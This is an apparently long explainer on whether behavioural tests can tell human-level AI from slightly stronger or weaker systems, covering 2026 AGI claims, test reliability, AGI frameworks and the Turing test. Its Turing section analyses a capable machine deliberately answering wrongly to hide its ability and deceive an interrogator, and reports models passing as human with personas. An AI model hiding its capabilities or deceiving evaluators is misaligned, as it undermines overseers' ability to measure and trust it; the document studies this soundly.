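# Telling human-level AI from slightly more or less capable AI: what behavioural tests can and cannot show

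## The question and the measurement ideas behind it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as intelligent as a person. Most of the evidence that a system has reached that level comes from behavioural tests, which measure only what the system does on a set of tasks, not how it works inside. Psychologists have given people such tests for more than a century, and much of what they learned about scores and errors also applies to machines. People who make public claims about AI often ignore those lessons, as a dispute in September 2026 showed.

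OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence.

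That seems plainly right for Huang. In March he had at least given a criterion, an AI that can create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention it in his September post, as Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Brockman's case is less clear. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) credits him with OpenAI's own formula, systems generally smarter than humans. Even if he meant that, the formula is not a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that the model to cross most people's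 threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one.

The AGI Society then compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game to Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a framework that separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Astra's results gave evidence on several of the proposed dimensions, but nobody had tested it directly on others. The review also warned against crediting one system with another's results. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had produced it. The review lists scores such as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but the percentage of tasks a system completes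 can't show whether it is above or below human level unless people have attempted the same tasks.

By November the claims went beyond human-level AI. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, but El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence. *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), from Anews, reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote the same day that superintelligence "is arriving". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. He replied that machines still cannot drive fully autonomously, while most 17-year-olds can learn to drive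 with 20 hours of practice, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

Musk and LeCun could both be right about the facts, because they were comparing machines with different people on different tasks. Musk was thinking of a problem that had defeated the best mathematicians for more than 160 years, and LeCun of a skill that ordinary teenagers learn in a few weeks.

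### The exact question

"Human level" here means a specified point in the distribution of human performance on specified tasks, such as the median for adults or the 90th percentile for professionals. The question is whether we can use a system's scores and people's scores to distinguish a system at that point from one slightly above or below it.

Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped bring the term AGI into use, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the human level is "an arbitrary point". He means that there is no reason to expect people to be the pinnacle of intelligence. If he is right, there is also no reason to expect a machine's scores to jump or stall as they pass the human average, so testers have to locate the human level without such a change to mark it.

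Telling a novice chess player from a champion is comparatively easy and can take a single game. Almost any opponent, opening or day will put the two in the same order, because the gap in skill between them is much larger than anything else that affects the result. When two test-takers are nearly equal, those other influences can decide the order, and a different set of questions or group of people may reverse it. Comparing a machine with people is further complicated because it may be far ahead on some tasks and behind on others, so its overall place depends on how much weight each task gets.

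Establishing that a system is *at* human level also requires evidence that it is neither meaningfully better nor meaningfully worse than people. Merely finding no difference on a test is not enough. If a person and a machine each answer seven out of ten questions correctly, their abilities may still differ widely.

### Scores, errors and populations

Ability is the lasting capacity that a test is meant to measure, and a score is the result on one occasion. For example, on the day Astra launched, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for it on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize had tested the model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that sets its memory, tools and form of input.

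Scores vary even when the harness is fixed. Measurement error is the part of a score that would change if the test were repeated with other questions, runs or people. A system that can answer 70% of all questions of some kind might get 66 right in one set of a hundred and 74 in the next. Psychologists write this as *X = T + E*, where *X* is the observed score, *T* is the average score over endlessly many repeats, and *E* is the error on this occasion.

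The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. A human baseline is the human result against which a system's score is compared, and the reference population is the group of people whom that baseline should represent. One widely cited definition of AGI takes a "well-educated adult" as its standard. To make this standard concrete, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks. One of them, Roytburg reports, is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten look more like superintelligence than AGI, which amounts to saying that the list uses a different reference population from the definition.

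A percentile is a rank within such a population, so someone at the 90th percentile scores higher than 90% of its members. The same performance can have very different percentiles in different populations. For example, a fluent speaker of two languages may translate better than 95% of all adults but worse than most professional translators.

Scores near the top of a test carry little information. This ceiling effect already affects the hardest mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, so a far more able successor could score at most 2.4 points higher.

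A test is reliable if it gives consistent results for the same test-takers, and valid if its scores support the conclusions drawn from them. A vocabulary quiz could rank a group in the same order every week and still be a poor guide to who can run a company. Johnson's objection to the Astra claims is about validity. She told Information Age that "a high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark" but cannot by itself show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. In the same article, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales made the narrower point that ARC-AGI-3 covers fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency and leaves out much else.

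Reliability has a formula, and it matters for near-equals. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers:

reliability = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *E*)

IQ scores in the general population have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15 points. If a test on this scale has a reliability of 0.9, which is high, its error has a standard deviation of 15 × √0.1, or about 4.7 points. In a group whose true levels have a standard deviation of only 5 points, the error is just as large but the real differences are much smaller. The reliability drops to 25 / (25 + 22.5), or about 0.53, which means that nearly half of the variation in the group's scores is noise. A test that reliably ranks members of the general public may therefore be unreliable for ranking a handful of similar AI systems.

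### Two overlapping curves

If a test measures perfectly, scores vary only because people differ. For example, two groups might take such a test and have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average 0.3 standard deviations higher than the other's. On the IQ scale, that would mean averages of 100 and 104.5.

The curves cross halfway between the two averages, 0.15 standard deviations from each. The area they share is twice the tail of one curve beyond the crossing point. The overlap is 2 × Φ(−0.15) = 2 × 0.440, or about 88%, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*.

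If we draw one member at random from each group and subtract the weaker group's score from the better group's, the difference has an average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances add. The probability that the better group's member scores higher is Φ(0.3/√2) = Φ(0.212), or about 58%, so it scores lower in about 42% of pairings.

| Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Overlap of the curves | Better group's member wins a random pairing | Share of the weaker group below the better group's average |
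|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 58% | 62% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% | 84% |
| 3 | 13% | 98% | 99.9% |

The bottom row is something like the novice and the champion. The question about human-level AI belongs in the top two.

The last column applies directly to a single AI system, even though one system is not a population. A system that performs steadily at 0.3 standard deviations above the average person outscores 62% of people, and one that performs steadily at 0.3 below outscores 38%. "A little below", "at" and "a little above" the human median therefore all fit between the 38th and the 62nd percentile. This may partly explain why sensible people disagree about the same model. If a system is slightly above average, more than a third of people would be correct to report that it does the work less well than they do.

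Measurement error makes the three positions even harder to tell apart. On the IQ scale they are 95.5, 100 and 104.5, so adjacent positions differ by 4.5 points. The error in one sitting of the reliable test above has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so one sitting cannot separate them. More questions and more runs reduce this error but not the spread among people, which reflects real differences.

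Even a gap this small is important. It barely shows in a random pairing, but it nearly doubles the proportion of very high performers. If the weaker group's average is set at 100 on the IQ scale, 2.3% of that group score above 130, which is two standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.5% of the better group.

### What hangs on the answer

OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were due to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI, until an amended deal of 27 April 2026 removed that link, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), by Tech Trenches. Other commercial interests remain. Nvidia sold the chips that trained Astra and put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, The Next Web reports. Huang's claim could still be true, but these interests are a reason to want a claim that outsiders can check.

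Developers also write safety thresholds in human terms. OpenAI treats a model as "critical" in cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this class, and the company restricted the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Small measurement errors matter most for systems close to such a threshold, because a developer who places a system on the wrong side may release it with too few safeguards or hold back a useful product for no benefit.

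Forecasts have the same weakness. Marcus and Brundage did set a threshold, counting success on eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality, although a system that manages seven may hardly differ from one that manages eight. Other predictions have no such rule. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said in October 2026 that a superintelligent system could be a year to 18 months away. NDTV, which reported the forecast, adds that there is no universally agreed threshold for superintelligence or AGI. People may therefore still disagree after 18 months about whether he was right.

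## What "human level" can mean

Rebecca Johnson's question about Astra, "Which humans?", has at least five common answers. People who say a machine has reached human level may be comparing it with the median adult, a typical adult with the relevant skill, an expert, the best person alive, or a group of people pooling their abilities.

These standards can differ widely even on a single task. Suppose the median adult solves 5% of a set of cryptic crossword clues, the median regular solver 50%, a strong competition solver 85% and the champion 98%. A program that solves 70% is above human level by the first two standards and below it by the other two. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because it comes from the choice of standard rather than from measurement error.

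A group sets another standard. If five regular solvers each have a separate 50% chance of getting a clue, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The program beats each solver individually but loses badly to the five together. Real solvers tend to get stuck on the same clues, so a real group would gain less. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing AI with individuals at all, because human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Their objection is reasonable when applied to what people achieve, since nobody could build an airliner alone. But if the group is the standard, no single person is at human level either, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a machine is slightly better or worse than a person.

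### Where the published definitions draw the line

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) tries to fix the standard in advance by comparing a system with adults who have the skill in question. A system is "Competent" at a task if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of those adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A 2025 revision renamed the Virtuoso level "Exceptional". A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, is a Virtuoso on this scale, while the modern program Stockfish is Superhuman.

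The restriction to skilled adults matters most for rare skills. If a share *s* of adults have a skill, and all other adults would do worse than any of them, a system at percentile *q* of the skilled group is at percentile 100 − *s* × (100 − *q*) of all adults.

| Share of adults with the skill | Competent (50th) | Expert (90th) | Virtuoso (99th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75th | 95th | 99.5th |
| 10% | 95th | 99th | 99.9th |
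| 1% | 99.5th | 99.9th | 99.99th |

A merely Competent system may therefore be better than three-quarters of adults or better than nearly all of them, depending on the task.

It is easy to confuse people who have a skill with people in general, and Morris and colleagues seem to do so when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people cannot draw well, but the Expert level requires a system to match or beat 90% of those who can.

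These levels apply to one task at a time. A "Competent AGI" has to be competent across a wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks or how many, so the framework has exact cut-offs for performance and not for generality. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are not consistent across all possible tasks either.

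A later Google DeepMind framework fills part of this gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones. The framework also changes the comparison group to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma.

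For each faculty, testers would work out what percentage of this sample a system outperforms. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. They also mention a stronger test, equalling the best score in the sample on every faculty, but warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. A maximum also grows with the size of the sample. On the IQ scale, the best of 100 randomly chosen people scores about 138 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 158, so a system at 150 would usually beat everyone in the small sample and lose to someone in the large one.

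*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model psychologists derived from over a century of research on mental tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. A score of 100% signifies AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
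|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's 57% is the share of available points it earned on a list of tasks, not the share of people it outperforms. We can infer little from it about the models of 2026. The full score is also harder to reach than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of it.

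*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it.

The broadest reference population belongs to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, who use everyone in the world. They give each question a level

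*L* = −log*_B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and *B* is a base that they estimate for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. "Human level" then becomes a position on such a scale. Since existing tests cover only narrow groups, they use language models to estimate how everyone else would have done. On anything that people learn at school, a system at the median of Burnell and colleagues' sample would probably be above the median of the world.

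### The claim that AI is already there

In the February 2026 *Nature* comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them, but they do not name a percentile. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", and that we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, we can tell that people have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator does not.

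Erika Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence in an article for the University of California. The first, "Turing-test level", consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs and, according to ZDNet Korea, consistently beating the top experts in several fields. Chen and his co-authors hold that large language models (LLMs) have reached the first two tiers and do not need the third. Johnson writes that few humans meet the third tier, and ZDNet Korea reports that none do. The argument works in either case, because it is unfair to demand such feats of a machine if we call people intelligent without them.

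That is a good reply to anyone who wants a machine to rival Einstein before calling it human-level, but the comment uses the term more loosely than the frameworks above. As ZDNet Korea summarises it, a child, an ordinary adult and Einstein all have general intelligence, each at a different level, so a system that qualifies could be anywhere in that range. Even if the comment is correct, we can't use it to tell whether a system is above or below the median adult.

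Some of the replies dispute what the systems can do. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro object that such claims confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often easy to game, with real-world flexibility. Better tests could settle that dispute. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds the definition itself inconsistent. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, yet they call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body, even though some cognitive tasks involve movement. They could answer that they only said "almost all" tasks, but then it matters how many tasks a system may fail, which Morris and colleagues also left open.

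The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the whole approach. He argues that the definition is circular because it explains intelligence in terms of cognitive tasks, and "cognitive" commonly means "requiring intelligence". He also finds it too broad, because a list of abilities cannot distinguish real intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal cannot distinguish it from pyrite. He thinks the essence of intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another, and that skill at mathematics or language only follows from it.

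He then argues that we already know the answer for computers. Stage magicians use sleight of hand and illusion, so a better act is no evidence of real magic. Computers, he says, likewise respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so better output is only a better simulation.

The circularity seems fixable, since researchers can list the tasks they mean. The analogy with magic is less convincing because it assumes that a physical process that manipulates symbols can never amount to understanding. That is disputed, whereas everyone agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic. Brains are physical too, and many of Feser's opponents would deny his view that the human intellect is not wholly physical.

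Even if Feser is right, his argument does not affect comparisons of performance. A reader commenting on his post asked whether he thinks there is any specific behaviour that computers will never manage. If there is none, a "mere simulation" could outscore 62% of adults on every test, and the tests would correctly place it slightly above the median.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a more modest argument in the discussion on Daily Nous. In principle, a large enough look-up table could respond correctly to anything a person types, and nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and we should weigh it together with everything else we know about the system. A good conversation is stronger evidence from an unaided person than from a computer that engineers built to produce one. This seems right to me as a point about evidence, but it concerns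 what produces a score, not how the score compares with people's.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we have no explanation for human cognitive behaviour other than intelligence, whereas we know that LLMs are statistically optimised to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In his view, this mechanism fully explains their behaviour, so we don't need to infer intelligence, and establishing AGI would require evidence of behaviour that the mechanism cannot explain.

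This standard is odd because a machine whose workings we fully understood could never pass, however well it performed. It is also not clear that we understand today's machines that well. We can know how developers train a model without knowing how it reaches a particular answer, and Erika Johnson quotes Bergen as saying that "we do not understand why we were successful".

### Above on some abilities, below on others

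Hendrycks and colleagues published their scores four months before the *Nature* comment, and the two groups reached opposite verdicts on similar systems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* attributes Hendrycks and colleagues' negative verdict to the systems' uneven abilities. The Hendrycks definition requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the full range of abilities, so a system that cannot store new memories does not meet it. The *Nature* comment requires breadth and depth but sets no minimum for each ability.

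A capability profile lists a system's levels on several abilities without combining them. One test-taker dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability. Its average is then at least as high however we weight the abilities, so the profiles are enough to rank the two. If neither dominates, each is better at something, and either can get the higher average if we put enough weight on its strengths.

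Dominance is rare, even among people. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the standard model of human abilities, in which a general factor, *g*, stands above the broad abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which makes a single score more informative, but the link is far from perfect. If scores on Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten, compared with one in 1,024 if the scores were uncorrelated.

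This makes the median a harder standard to meet than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median on even one faculty "shows significant cognitive weaknesses", but with those correlations, ten people in 11 would also fall below the median on at least one. They also write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the half consists of different people each time. A system exactly at the median on all ten would match or beat only one person in 11 on every faculty.

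When a system is better than the typical human at some tasks and worse at others, the verdict depends on how the tasks are weighted. Consider a system at the 90th percentile of adults in mathematics, the 60th in writing and the 20th in learning from experience. With equal weights its average is (90 + 60 + 20) / 3, or about 57, so it seems slightly above the human median. An employer who cares mostly about learning on the job might use weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The same system then averages 18 + 18 + 10 = 46, slightly below the median, though neither result contains an error.

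Averaging percentiles is rough because ten percentile points near the top represent a much larger difference in ability than ten in the middle. But the result still switches from above to below when we change the weights, even if we use standard deviations instead. The three results are then +1.28, +0.25 and −0.84, which average +0.23 with equal weights and −0.09 with the employer's. Both averages are closer to zero than the gap of 0.3 that represented "slightly above" and "slightly below" in the earlier example.

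People who agree on equal weights can still disagree about how far a strength should make up for a weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* compares models under different averaging rules. An ordinary average lets a strength fully offset a weakness, while other rules penalise low scores more heavily. These rules give the following results for the same three percentiles.

| Rule, with equal weights | Result |
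|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 48 |
| Harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of the reciprocals) | 39 |
| Lowest score only | 20 |

Leaving out an ability amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed among their ten abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues treat it separately, partly because it depends on hardware. Leaving out speed raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 60% (54 points out of 90). Leaving out the storage of long-term memories instead would raise it to 63%. Someone free to choose any weights could give GPT-5 any score from 0% (all the weight on storing memories) to 100% (all of it on mathematics).

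Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that their total score could mislead. A system might score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. That is sensible, but a profile alone does not show whether a system is slightly above human level. To judge that, someone has to decide what the system is for and weight the abilities to suit that purpose.

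### How wide the human range is

If a system improves steadily, the time it spends near human level depends on how far apart people are in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks they are very close together. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he pictured a scale of intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee well below the "village idiot" and Einstein only slightly above him. The gap between the two people looks enormous to us, he argued, because we spend our lives comparing people with one another.

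Yudkowsky also argues from biology that the village idiot and Einstein have brains of the same basic design. Complex brain machinery depends on many genes working together, and in a species that reproduces sexually, nearly everyone must carry those genes, or children would rarely inherit a working set. On this view, a machine might take decades to reach the village idiot's level and then pass Einstein's so quickly that it looks like a sudden jump.

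AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, has looked at how long machines took to cross the human range on particular tasks. They took about 50 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play in chess, and more than 30 years in Go. In image classification, they took only about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

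We can use the time a system takes to cross the human range to estimate roughly how long it stays near the median. About 99.7% of people are within three standard deviations of the average, a range of six. The band within 0.3 standard deviations of the average is a tenth of that range. At an even pace, a machine that took 50 years to cross the range would spend five years in the band, and one that took three years would spend about four months. If the crossing took six months, as it might on Yudkowsky's view, the machine would spend less than three weeks there.

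What testers need to do depends on how long the band lasts. If it lasts for years, developers will release many systems within it, and small differences between those systems and people will matter for a long time. If it lasts for weeks, one model may be clearly below the median and its successor clearly above, with no system in between to test.

The histories are evidence against a narrow human range in individual skills, but they don't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about general intelligence. A chess beginner and a champion differ in years of practice as well as talent, so the range in chess partly reflects training. And machines could cross even a wide range quickly if researchers, money and computing power made progress fast enough.

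An uneven AI system passes through the human range at different times for different abilities. By 2025, GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. If its successors reach the human median in memory last, their other abilities will have had longer to improve, so the first system to match the median adult on every ability may be far above that adult on most of them.

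## Why the Turing test does not rank intelligence

A test can avoid choosing which abilities to measure and how to weight them by letting a person talk to the machine about anything. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed such a test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He started from a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would misidentify the players as often as before.

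Gender plays no part in the version most people now call the Turing test. An interrogator talks to a person and a machine, which both try to seem human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

One of Turing's sample questions is a sum, 34957 plus 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The right answer is 105721, and the witness's mistake is the one a person makes by forgetting to carry a one. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would get some sums wrong on purpose to confuse the interrogator. A machine that is better than people at arithmetic therefore has to hide this to pass.

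### Scores that peak at the human level

This is the basis of an argument against using the test to rank machines. It has three premises:

1. A test measures how able a system is only if expected scores rise with ability.
2. In an imitation test, expected scores are highest for systems that resemble people, because a more able system gives itself away by being too good.
3. A more able system may also imitate human limits, and then it scores as well as a system that really has them.

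It follows that a pass sets no upper limit on a system's ability.

The first premise is slightly too strong. A driving test does not show which of two licensed drivers is better, but it does show that both have reached a certain standard. The more serious problem arises when scores rise and then fall as ability increases. Water is densest at about 4 °C, so its density is almost the same at 2 °C as at 6 °C, and nobody could distinguish those two temperatures by density alone.

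The second premise is easy to check for sums. Suppose that people get each sum right 80% of the time and that the interrogator gives both witnesses ten sums. The interrogator knows only whether the machine is better or worse than people at arithmetic. If the machine is better, the interrogator picks the witness with fewer right answers as the human. If it is worse, the interrogator picks the witness with more. If the witnesses tie, the interrogator tosses a coin.

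| Share of sums the machine gets right | Share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 70% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 100% | 5% |

A flawless machine does slightly worse here than one that gets half the sums wrong.

But this is only true of machines that answer as well as they can. If every machine did that, a pass would set an upper limit on a machine's ability, because anything much better than people would fail. The third premise removes that limit. If the flawless machine deliberately gets one sum in five wrong, its success rate rises from 5% to 50%. An interrogator who sees that 50% cannot tell whether the machine could have done better.

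Hiding an ability across a whole conversation is harder than hiding it in arithmetic, since the machine has to know what people find difficult and what their mistakes look like. Turing thought a fault in the machine would probably show in an unsuitable choice of mistake. Still, the third premise only requires that some highly able systems can hide their abilities this way, and we would expect a more able system to know more about how people go wrong.

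The test does not rank people by intelligence either. If a second person took the machine's place, the interrogator would have little evidence for telling which of the two was supposed to be the machine, so a median adult and a prize-winning mathematician would presumably do about equally well.

Passing the Turing test does not reliably set a lower limit on a machine's ability, because the machine can avoid questions that would expose its weaknesses. Where it has to answer, it can pretend to be weaker than it is but not stronger, so a machine that can get only half the sums right cannot reach 80% by pretending. But when the interrogator asks Turing's sample witness for a sonnet, the witness declines and says he never could write poetry. Plenty of people would say the same, so the reply does not suggest that the witness is a machine, and a machine could hide many weaknesses this way.

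Scientific American calls the test "too easily gamed" because a machine can win by deception. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversational programs, provides some evidence for this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people on all sides conceded that the early entrants built their programs only to win the minor prize for the year's best competitor, and did not expect the same strategies to lead to a real pass. This shows that tricks can raise a program's score, but not that they are enough to pass. The lower limit that a pass sets on a machine's intelligence depends on the interrogator. A long examination by someone who knows machines' weaknesses would set a much higher limit than five minutes of chat.

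### A test for seagulls

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed that anything able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent, but objected that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass it. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify anything that they cannot tell from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. The philosophers have a test for flying like a seagull, and French thought the Turing test was likewise a test for "culturally-oriented human intelligence". He also complained that the Turing test does not allow for degrees, although spiders, sparrows, dogs, children and adults clearly differ in intelligence.

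To expose a machine, French would ask it questions such as "Rate dry leaves as hiding places", on a scale from 0 to 10. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but most people know that children hide in piles of them, and French suggests a rating of about 4. The interrogator would first put a long list of such questions to a group of people, then decide that the human is the witness whose answers are closer to the group's averages.

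French thinks that nobody could draw a line that bans these questions as unfair, because ordinary questions depend on the same unconscious associations. He gives the example of a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Its experience of cycling, crawling and wearing trousers would differ from ours, and so would its associations. The test would detect this difference, even though the position of the being's eyes has nothing to do with its intelligence.

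Turing had already considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person, and called it "a very strong one". He answered that we need not worry about it if a machine passes anyway. This reply lets us still treat a pass as evidence of thinking, but it concedes most of French's argument, because it accepts that a machine's failure may be no evidence that it can't think.

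Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, replies that part of understanding depends much less on culture. An interrogator could ask, for example, what *ijk* should become if *abc* becomes *abd*. A machine that failed to grasp the pattern would reveal itself as a machine, whether or not it had ever played in dry leaves. I think this is right, but it helps intelligence testing more than it helps the Turing test. If questions like this have good and bad answers, we can simply mark the answers without requiring anyone to pretend to be human.

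French's scoring rule also has a problem, because a machine's answers could be closer to the human average than a typical person's. If a typical person's ratings are 2 points away from the group's average and a machine's are only 1 point away, the interrogator will usually pick the machine as the human. French thought it virtually impossible to program in all the necessary associations, but large language models learn associations from enormous amounts of human writing. Whether they have learned enough to answer his questions well is an empirical question, but if they have, they could win by giving more typical answers than any real person.

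If French is instead right that no machine without a human life could answer his questions as a person would, even a very able system might be unable to imitate people, and the third premise would be less plausible. But a pass would still set no upper limit on a system's intelligence, because the system could share all our associations about dry leaves and be far better than us at everything else.

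### The experiment of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party version with 126 psychology undergraduates, then repeated it with 158 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

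Some of the models received only the rules, some recent news and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and does not have "expansive world knowledge".

| System | Share of games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
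| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 21% |

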